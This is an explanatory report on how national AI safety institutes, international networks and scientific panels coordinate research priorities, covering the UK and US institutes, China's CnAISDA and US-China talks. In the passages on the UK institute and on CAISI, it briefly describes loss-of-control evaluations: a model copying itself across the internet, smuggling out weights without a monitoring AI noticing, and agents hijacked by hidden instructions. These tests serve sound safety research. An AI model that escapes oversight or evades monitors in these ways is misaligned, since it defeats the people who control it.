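# International coordination on AI safety research agendas: how national institutes and scientific panels align their priorities

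## Which bodies set AI safety research priorities, and what does aligning them mean?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems can cause harm and how to measure, prevent or limit that harm. Since 2023, several governments have set up public institutes to do some of this research, and larger groups of governments have turned to scientific panels for a shared account of the evidence. Many of these bodies also write research agendas, which are published lists, ranked or unranked, of questions they want researchers to study. They compare and merge their lists to avoid repeating one another's research. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), described this as economies of scale, since institutes that coordinate can save time, staff and money.

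These agendas are not binding. A government can help write one, publicly welcome it and then fund something else. A claim that countries have "aligned their research" therefore means little unless readers know which bodies aligned their priorities and how closely.

### What counts as AI safety research

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists dozens of research problems.

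In an uplift study, researchers give some volunteers an AI model and others only the ordinary internet, set everyone the same task and compare the results. The difference is what the model adds, according to the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If the task resembles a step in making a weapon, the difference is a rough measure of danger.

Another is filtering training data, in which developers exclude weapons-related material before training a model. The Singapore group rates this as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

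A third is watermarking, in which developers embed a mark, often an invisible one, in synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has made or substantially altered) so that others can tell where it came from. Bengio and colleagues think the main barrier here is getting companies to adopt common standards. So even a list of research priorities includes items for which more research may not be what is needed.

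Organizations define AI safety research differently. The Singapore group includes only technical work on general-purpose AI, leaving out policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. CSIS also counts what it calls process-based safety, which covers how companies build, monitor and document their models. Estimates of how much money goes into safety research, or how many papers it produces, therefore depend on the definition used.

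Much of the institutes' work concerns evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In a cyber evaluation, for example, testers might give a model flawed software and record whether it finds a way in. British civil servants use the word differently, and HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) defines it as the assessment of a public programme after officials have approved it and put it into practice.

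### Institutes, networks, panels and funders

A national institute is a government-backed office that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whatever its official name. Britain now has an AI Security Institute, Singapore gave the job to its existing Digital Trust Centre, and the EU sends its AI Office to the institutes' meetings. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the earliest three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. The EU AI Office differs because it also regulates the European AI market. All of these bodies have staff, so they can quickly start work on a question they think is important.

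The main network linking such institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. This report uses "the Network" for both names. In their founding mission statement, the members described the Network as a forum and planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries "in line with our mandates" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), meaning that each member still answers to its own government.

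Governments appoint or nominate experts to scientific panels, which assess evidence but cannot make rules or award grants. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, has an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, but an independent writing team decides the final text. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. The UN has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, with at most two from any one country or employer. Each year they must synthesise existing research on the non-military uses of AI in a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. The report's scope is much wider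 than safety as the Singapore group defines it. The seven domains that the United Nations (2026) listed for the first report include the economy, human rights and culture.

Government research agencies, companies and charities also set priorities through the research they choose to fund, even if they publish no agenda. When the Network first met, TIME reported $11 million in funding for research on the risks of synthetic content from government agencies and foundations, including South Korea and the Knight Foundation.

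| Kind of body | What it can do about a research question | What it cannot do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | Study it with its own staff | Direct another country's research | UK AI Security Institute |
| Network | Compare members' plans, agree on methods, run joint tests | Order a member to take the question up | The Network |
| Scientific panel | Assess the evidence and point out gaps | Make rules or award grants | UN Panel |
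| Funder | Pay researchers to study it | Make sure that they find an answer | Knight Foundation |

Two documents are hard to classify. The Singapore Consensus comes from a conference that the Singapore government organised and that academics, company researchers and institute staff attended. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is even harder to classify. It comes from the World Internet Conference, a China-based forum outside the Network, and states that its conclusions do not represent any institution or country. It lists five priorities for international coordination, starting with model evaluations whose results countries can compare. Most of the five concern how governments should work together, so the document is only partly a research agenda.

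Some of the same people also work on several of these efforts. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the Consensus's lead writers in 2026, also worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Because of this overlap, shared priorities in these documents are weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than they would be if unconnected groups had written them.

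### From Bletchley to the UN Panel

- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Countries agree on the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain and the United States announce their institutes.
- 21 May 2024: at a second summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU issue the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science.
- 21 November 2024: the Network starts work in San Francisco.
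- 26 April 2025: more than 100 people from 11 countries meet in Singapore to discuss the first Singapore Consensus, published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A second meeting, in May 2026, leads to the revised edition.
- 26 August 2025: the UN General Assembly creates the UN Panel, without a vote.
- 1 July 2026: the UN Panel releases its first report, a preliminary one. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

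Britain called the Bletchley summit to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI" (the most capable systems of the day), according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The result was mostly a statement of shared concern, but it also covered research. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants set out to build a common scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies in each country to deal with them. They also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research".

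The network that followed was much less inclusive. Twenty-eight countries and the EU took part at Bletchley, including China, but the Seoul Statement had eleven signatories, and China was not among them. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not join the Network, while Kenya joined without having signed. Chinese scientists have been more involved in the shared work than Chinese government offices. Four members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee work at Chinese institutions, and China has a nominee on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report.

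### What the signatories promised at Seoul

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which is about a page long, is the closest thing the Network has to a founding promise. Its signatories "affirm", "acknowledge" and "recognise" various things, then describe steps they "may" take, including sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, and exchanging evaluations or building them together. The qualifiers "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear three times in total.

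In the one sentence that bears directly on research agendas, the signatories "intend to coordinate our efforts to maximise efficiency, define priorities, report progress", among other things. An outsider could check at least two of these by looking for a written list of priorities and for progress reports. But the signatories named no research questions, sums of money, deadlines or recipients for the reports. They also did not say they would follow the priorities they defined, so a government could help draw up a list and then ignore it without breaking anything it had signed. CSIS noticed the same gap a few months later and urged the members to settle their goals, deliverables and timelines before they met in San Francisco.

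In its press release that day, the UK government said the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch an international network", but the Statement itself contains only a "shared ambition" to develop one. Despite this loose wording, the governments opened the Network, the most concrete step they had mentioned, six months later.

### Four degrees of alignment

"Alignment" has a second meaning in this field that can trip up a newcomer. AI researchers use it for the work of making a system behave as its designers intend. Research funders use it for bringing separate programmes into line with each other, and that is the sense that matters here. It comes in degrees. To see them, suppose that Norway, Chile and Ghana, none of which belongs to the Network, each open a national institute. (Everything about these three institutes is invented.)

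The institutes might begin by exchanging plans. Each would send the others its work programme for the coming year, and the Norwegian institute might learn that the Chilean one is already building a test for AI agents that make bank payments. The Norwegian institute could then drop its own version or continue with it, since exchanging plans creates no obligation.

Next, the three institutes could agree on a list. Their directors might meet in Accra and publish ten questions, with the security of payment agents at the top. This is a bigger public step than exchanging plans, but it can make duplication worse. If all three institutes start on question one, they will do the same work three times and leave the other nine questions untouched. Some repetition is useful as a check on results, but the institutes can get that without a joint list.

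Dividing the work addresses that problem. Chile studies payment agents, Ghana speech models in West African languages, and Norway watermarks. But each country then depends on the others, so if Chile's next government closes its institute, nobody will be studying payment agents.

Finally, governments could pool their money. Each might put two million euros into a single grant programme, with one committee choosing the projects. Norwegian taxes may then pay for a laboratory in Santiago, which makes this the hardest degree of alignment to justify to the public at home. It is also the easiest for outsiders to verify, because the spending is recorded in accounts.

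Countries need not take these steps in order, and real cases often fall between them. The British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each wrote about a different open question in testing, such as how much evaluators should disclose. This comes close to dividing the work, although the work was only a set of blog posts.

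European governments have been aligning research priorities for longer in other sciences. In 2008 the European Commission proposed "joint programming", under which member states would voluntarily draw up common research agendas and then either coordinate their existing programmes or pool resources. Two years later, only 1.47% of government research budgets in the EU went to programmes that member states financed and coordinated across borders, according to the High Level Group for Joint Programming's *Alignment in the context of Joint Programming Initiatives* (2014), a report by national research officials.

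The same officials proposed a stricter definition of alignment than most announcements about AI would meet. Under their definition, countries must modify their national programmes, priorities or activities "as a consequence of" adopting joint priorities. Exchanging plans or publishing a list of priorities is therefore not enough by itself.

Additionality, the term for that last condition, is the part of the funding or research that would not have happened without the shared agenda. For example, if Norway announced ten million euros for watermarking research a month after the Accra meeting, but the ministry had already budgeted seven million the year before, at most three million could be additional. If the ministry found the other three million because of a scandal over faked videos, none of the funding would be additional.

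Additionality is hard to measure because a change that follows an agreement was not necessarily caused by it. The European officials told member states to identify how much their programmes had changed since they signed up to a joint agenda, but this doesn't show how much of the change was due to the agenda. AI is growing so fast that nearly everything in the field has changed since 2023. Araujo and colleagues had the same problem in 2024 when they looked at a loosely organised Chinese AI Safety Network. Its English-language website described several projects, but the researchers could not tell whether the network had contributed anything to them or whether the member institutions would have done the work anyway.

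## What do countries gain and risk by sharing a research agenda, even with rivals?

A shared research agenda can change what governments fund without making anyone safer. It helps only if countries learn more by following it than they would from separate plans. There are two reasons to expect this. Many countries can use the same piece of safety research, so each is tempted to let others pay for it. Institutes that plan alone may also all study the same few problems and neglect the rest. A shared agenda does more to direct work toward neglected problems than to get countries to share the cost.

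### Who pays for knowledge that everyone can use?

Published safety research is close to what economists call a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and whose owner cannot easily keep anyone out. If the British institute publishes a reliable test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen, the Kenyan government can use the test and Britain loses nothing. The benefit is also global, since a pathogen made in one country could infect people in any other.

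Each government, however, compares the cost of research with the benefit to its own citizens. Suppose, for illustration, that a test costs €10 million to develop and is worth €4 million to each of ten countries. Together the countries would gain €40 million, yet none would pay for the test alone, and each would be best off if the other nine paid. Economists call this free riding. It matters less when one country has much more at stake. If the test is worth €15 million to a country with several leading AI companies, that country has reason to pay the whole cost, and the others get the test for nothing.

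Shortly before the Network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo) described the British institute as the best resourced and said it had played a central supporting role across projects. British and American offices were also doing the administrative work, since the Network had no secretariat. The paper suggested that members might one day pay contributions based on factors such as GDP. Without some such arrangement, a shared agenda identifies research that deserves money but gives governments little new reason to fund it, beyond the wish to look cooperative.

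The public-good argument also applies only to what institutes are able to share. When institutes exchange evaluation results, fewer of them repeat the same test, and those without access to a company's unreleased model still learn what it can do. But many companies let institutes test their models voluntarily, and Adan and colleagues pointed out that a company may be less willing to do so if it knows that more governments will see the results. Wider sharing could therefore reduce the amount of knowledge that evaluations produce.

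### Eight teams and four problems

An invented example, far simpler than real research, can show how much is lost when institutes duplicate work. Two institutes have four teams each, and there are four problems. Each team works on one problem and solves it with probability p, independently of the other teams. A second solution to the same problem adds nothing.

If both institutes choose the same two problems and split their teams evenly, each of those problems gets four teams. All four fail with probability (1 − p)⁴, so the expected number of problems solved is 2 × [1 − (1 − p)⁴]. If the institutes spread their teams over all four problems, each problem gets two teams, and the expected number is 4 × [1 − (1 − p)²].

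A fairer assumption is that, without coordination, each institute picks two problems at random and puts two teams on each, because institutes that never speak to each other would not always pick the same two.

| How the institutes choose | Expected problems solved, p = 0.5 | Expected problems solved, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both staff the same two problems | 1.875 | 0.69 |
| Each picks two problems at random | 2.44 | 0.72 |
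| They spread over all four problems | 3 | 0.76 |

Spreading the teams solves 60% more problems than doubling up at p = 0.5, but only about 10% more at p = 0.1. (In general, spreading multiplies the expected number solved by 2 / [1 + (1 − p)²].) The gain shrinks because a team's effort is wasted only when another team has solved the same problem, which seldom happens when solutions are rare. Compared with random choice, spreading solves about 23% more problems at p = 0.5 and 5% more at p = 0.1.

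Dividing the work helps most with tasks that institutes already know how to do, such as translating an existing test into ten languages. Assigning several teams to a problem that nobody knows how to solve is much less wasteful than it seems.

That conclusion depends on the teams taking different approaches. If every team on a problem takes the same approach and they all succeed or fail together, the extra teams add nothing, and spreading out doubles the number of problems solved, whatever p is. Two institutes with very different methods therefore have less to gain from dividing up the problems than two institutes that hire from the same laboratories and read the same papers.

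### When the shared list leaves something out

The example treats all four problems as equally important. Suppose instead that only one matters much, say how to keep control of a model that works unsupervised for days, and that nobody knows in advance which one it is. If the institutes agree on two problems and leave this one out, none of the eight teams will work on it.

An institute choosing alone could also leave out the important problem. But if two institutes choose separately and each has an even chance of leaving it out, both do so only a quarter of the time, whereas a joint committee with the same odds leaves no team working on it half the time. At p = 0.5, the chance that someone solves the problem is 61% with separate lists and 47% with a joint one. Agreeing to cover all four problems would raise the chance to 75%, so the risk comes from agreeing on a short list.

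A joint committee should make better judgments than one institute because its members can correct each other, but how much better depends on how differently they think. The main AI safety reports and lists share some authors, so a topic those authors overlook could be missing from several documents.

Institutes can guard against the list missing a problem with only a fairly small loss on the listed ones. Each institute could have three of its teams follow the two-problem list and let the fourth pick any problem not on it. The chance of solving each listed problem then falls from 94% to 88%, again at p = 0.5, while the chance of solving the forgotten one rises from zero to 44%.

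Repeating work also helps to confirm that a solution works, a benefit the example ignores because it assumes that everyone can recognise a solution. In safety research this is often hard. Suppose that half of all proposed safeguards work, and that a team's test passes all of these but also one in five of the rest. A safeguard that passes then has an 83% chance of working, and passing a second team's independent test raises this to 96%. The extra assurance is probably worth a team's time for a safeguard against help with biological weapons, but perhaps not for a label on synthetic images. If both teams run the same faulty software, however, they will probably make the same mistake, and the second test will add very little assurance.

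### Which research can rivals share?

Rival governments also care about who gets ahead, but both sides can benefit from sharing safety research that gives away little advantage. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

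*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) takes this case from the literature and looks for similar openings in AI. It considers four ways in which joint safety research could backfire. The research might advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including their harmful abilities; help one rival more than the other; expose other national secrets, such as the weak points of a country's networks; or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper then uses these risks to assess four areas where people have already started or proposed cooperation.

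| Area | Example | Why sharing may be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a claim about how much computing power a company used to train a model | Checking a claim need not improve anyone's model | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself, or one side plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | The parties mostly write down what they all know | A country steers the rules to favour its own companies |
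| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | Each side can more easily notice what the other is doing on it | One side uses the computers to build something dangerous |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | A test measures a model and does not itself improve it | Ways of drawing out a model's full abilities help a rival improve its own |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be less challenging areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Much of their reasoning depends on whether cooperation produces new knowledge about a system. Verification only confirms or refutes what a company has already said, for example that it trained a model on a certain dataset, whereas evaluators try to find out something new. To do that well, they need to get the best performance they can out of a model, and the techniques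 they use can be valuable in themselves. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their reasoning models.

The ranking does not hold for everything within these broad areas. Rivals could study bias, or why test questions that leak into training data inflate a model's scores, without touching on national security. Sharing general software for running evaluations also carries little risk, and Singapore and Britain have both released some. But some verification work requires detailed knowledge about chips that neither side wants to share with the other. Research that is politically safe to share can also be a long way from producing anything useful. Methods for proving that a language model meets a specification, for example, were badly underdeveloped when Bucknall and colleagues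 wrote.

These are reasoned judgements. The researchers did not test them on actual joint projects or estimate how much cooperation in each area would help. None of the 22 authors gives a Chinese affiliation, so the analysis is also a poor guide to which topics Chinese officials would consider safe. There is some evidence that their preferences differ, since the China-based World Internet Conference put comparable evaluations first on its list, while Bucknall and colleagues regard evaluations as one of the harder areas for cooperation.

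### The worry about leaks

People who oppose sharing with rivals can point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improves performance. A country that helped a rival master it would make the rival's models both better behaved and more capable. Other methods may well have both effects, and researchers may not know which ones do until after they have shared the work.

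Research on some subjects can also expose sensitive information. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would share with a rival.

Those in favour reply that governments can choose what to share. Adan and colleagues thought institutes could exchange definitions of incidents, evaluation software, and views on which models to test, while keeping back details of a model's architecture and the techniques for drawing out its abilities. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws, which would make backdoors harder to hide. Cooperation can also bring in information. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities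 (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

A research agenda is only a list of questions, so countries can share one without working together. Bucknall and colleagues call it coordination when countries agree on goals and pursue them separately, and collaboration when they work together. Two rivals could agree that someone should study how to verify training runs without ever giving each other access to a laboratory, a model or code. Most ways to plant a backdoor or copy a technique arise only once people work together.

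This is a good answer to the fear of leaks, but if rivals remove every sensitive topic from their list, they may remove some of the most important ones, such as whether a model can help to make chemical weapons. Each country would then have to study those topics alone or with close allies. Adan and colleagues recommended roughly this within the Network, suggesting that methods for national security evaluations might be best kept among members that already share intelligence.

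### China's own safety association

China has never been a member of the Network. Before the first meeting, Adan and colleagues proposed ways to involve it without admitting it fully. China could become an associate member, able to join working groups but not vote, or the Network could invite particular Chinese scientists and laboratories as observers. They thought projects with a fixed end date would suit such partners best, because a collaboration that went badly would soon be over.

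In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), alongside the AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the launch as a bid for a say in international discussions after China's exclusion from the Network. The eight founding institutions include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry.

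CnAISDA differs from a national institute like Britain's. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), based on dozens of interviews, concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad. Some of its members tested advanced models, but CnAISDA itself did not. The members' tests covered familiar dangers, such as advice on making hazardous chemicals, and answers that the Chinese government thinks harmful to the country's image. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* called CnAISDA a loose network with no secretariat or executive body.

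CnAISDA's standing with the government is also unclear. Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claim of official support credible but could not establish the exact relationship. One of those leaders is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and another, Xue Lan, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. A foreign institute that agreed on priorities with CnAISDA would therefore be dealing with people the government listens to. But the institute could not assume that CnAISDA's members would change their research as a result, much less that the government would pay for it.

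CnAISDA has kept up its diplomatic work. In July 2026 it held a closed-door discussion of evaluations, standards and cooperation in Shanghai. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, all of which belong to the Network. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), a report by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, says that Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, called for open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. The institute, which co-hosted the event, reported no joint project.

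### Talks between scientists and between governments

Scientists from China and the West have found it easier to agree than their governments have. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and in AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner. Chinese scientists have also contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

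They also meet in semi-official settings, the best known being the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and mostly Western experts. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* counted three meetings by the time of writing, all of which led to joint statements of concern. At one of them, in Venice, the participants singled out verification as a topic for cooperation. That is partly why Bucknall and colleagues chose to examine it, so their endorsement of the topic is not independent of the one in Venice. At a dialogue held alongside the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for research on systems that are safe by design, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter's summary of the conference.

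Official contact has been more sporadic. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments agreed to a new round of safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. That September they announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence".

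The clearest link to research came on 10 November, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be the weakest form of alignment. Neither Bessent nor the September statements named a research question that the two countries would divide up or fund together.

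Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The main AI result Bessent announced afterwards was that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

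## How far do the national institutes' own priorities differ?

National institutes mostly agree on what to test first. Nearly all of them work on how to evaluate AI models reliably, and the British, American and EU bodies all check whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The institutes differ more over other harms. Canada, Japan and India, for example, have included bias in their programmes. The two largest shifts in priorities so far came in 2025, when Britain took bias off its institute's list and the United States rewrote its institute's whole mandate.

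### The institutes side by side

The table below counts a topic as a priority if an institute, or the government behind it, names the topic in a mandate, research agenda or programme. Britain has published a detailed agenda, while the American centre works from a list of six tasks. For the other bodies, the table relies mainly on founding announcements and early programmes, most from 2024 and 2025, so it may miss recent changes. It also cannot show how much an institute spends on each topic.

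Institutes may study topics they do not list. The British AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* says that the institute cannot publish all of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. The agenda lists "dual-use science", the risks from AI that is very good at scientific tasks, as one of its six areas but gives no details.

The best-funded institute is in Britain, although the most advanced AI companies are in the United States. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

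| Body | Legal role | Budget or staff | Stated priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body that tests models by agreement with companies | About $80 million a year; £120 million more announced in October 2026 | Cyberattacks, dual-use science, crime, autonomous systems, effects on society, manipulation |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Part of the standards agency NIST; works with companies by voluntary agreement | $10 million a year | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models; competition with rivals; standards |
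| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Office in the federal industry department, with no regulatory powers | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Academic safety research and government-directed projects, including fake evidence in courts and bias against dialects |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Office in a public IT agency; issues voluntary guidance | – | Evaluation and red-teaming guides covering toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security |
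| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Part of a state research institute; the AI Basic Act provides for it | About 30 staff planned at launch (2024) | Technical limitations, human misuse, loss of control |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University centre that the government gave the role | S$50 million for the host centre (2022) | Testing, safe model design, tracing and checking content, governance |
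| France (INESIA) | Partnership of existing state bodies, with no legal status of its own | – | National security risks, support for AI regulation, reliability of models |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | More than 125 staff (2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Office in the federal industry department | A$29.9 million (announced 2025) | Testing new models, tracking emerging risks and harms |

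The budget figures are not directly comparable. Some cover one year and others several, and Singapore's went to a centre that also had other work. (Canada's institute also goes by CAISI, but here the acronym always means the American centre.)

India and Kenya fit the table less well. India is outside the Network. In January 2025 its government announced an institute that would spread research among universities and other partners, and the first projects in its programme dealt with subjects such as bias, privacy and making a model forget part of its training data. Kenya joined the Network without a dedicated institute. Its national AI strategy for 2025–2030 prioritises digital infrastructure, data and local research, which come before model testing for a country with few advanced models of its own.

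### Britain swaps safety for security

When Britain launched its institute in November 2023, the government said the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the unlikely event that humanity loses control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, describes a stronger focus on security risks, including those to national security.

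The government openly dropped one subject, announcing that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. It argued, partly on economic grounds, that protecting people from criminals and hostile states would help them trust AI, which would help AI spread and the economy grow. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change.

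The research agenda that followed in May 2025 mostly supports what Kyle said. It still includes AI's effects on society and its power to manipulate people, which a narrow reading of "security" might have excluded. The institute chooses its subjects by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes the risk much worse, and whether a government body is best placed to work on a solution. Ordinary bias, such as in a hiring tool, would probably fail the second and third tests even if ministers had never mentioned bias.

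Since changing its name, the AI Security Institute has continued to study loss of control, in which an AI system acts harmfully and people cannot stop or correct it. The institute lists the abilities a system would need to escape human control, then tests for each of them on imitation websites and networks. It built 50 such tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model must smuggle out a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI model noticing. In *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the institute says it both conducts and funds research on solutions to loss of control and misuse. The Alignment Project, one of its grant programmes, pays for research on how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security.

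The switch to security added work on crime. Government experts and the institute wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. Researchers reworded the requests to make a larger set, ran them on several models and had another AI model grade each response as a refusal, insubstantial or substantial. This measures whether a model will help, but not whether its help would make a criminal more successful. The institute planned uplift studies to measure that. It was also exploring ways to combat child sexual abuse material, which its agenda calls an emerging area.

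In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards. The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it complements the institute's work on dual-use science. But Britain will now have a second public body with a claim on funding for AI and biology.

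A month later, loss of control was at the top of the British political agenda. On 29 November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The institute called it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

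That attention may cause trouble for the institute. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. It needs companies' cooperation to test their models, and companies might cooperate less if they expected its findings to lead to new rules.

### The United States changes its institute twice

The American institute's troubles began as Britain was renaming its own institute. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration had not invited the institute's staff to Paris and was targeting the institute in its mass firings of recent hires.

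In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he argued that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd because the institute had no power to regulate anyone.

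The old institute set out to study risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In Lutnick's six tasks, only national security remains as a reason for testing models. The centre must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and his examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among them, and the word "demonstrable" may also discourage work on it, since in 2025 the risk was still largely a prediction.

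Much of the practical work continued. CAISI stayed inside NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and kept testing models under voluntary agreements with companies. It also kept the old institute's taskforce on national security tests, which brings together several departments and continued to expand under CAISI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the reform as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

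MacKenzie was right about the tests but left out what Lutnick added. CAISI now has to compare American models with those of rivals, look for backdoors and foreign influence in the rivals' models, and follow the international competition in AI. It must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and help the United States to dominate international AI standards. Other members of the Network therefore work with a centre whose official job includes resisting some of the rules they might want to write. CAISI has been open about taking part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

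Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March show how far CAISI's aims and daily work had diverged. Three of its five focus areas were spreading AI through the American economy, making other countries more receptive to American AI, and tracking competition with China. The other two were deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. But the evaluations in the slides resembled the UK institute's. CAISI tested models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities. It also built a simulated office system, with thousands of invented files, to test whether attackers could hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions.

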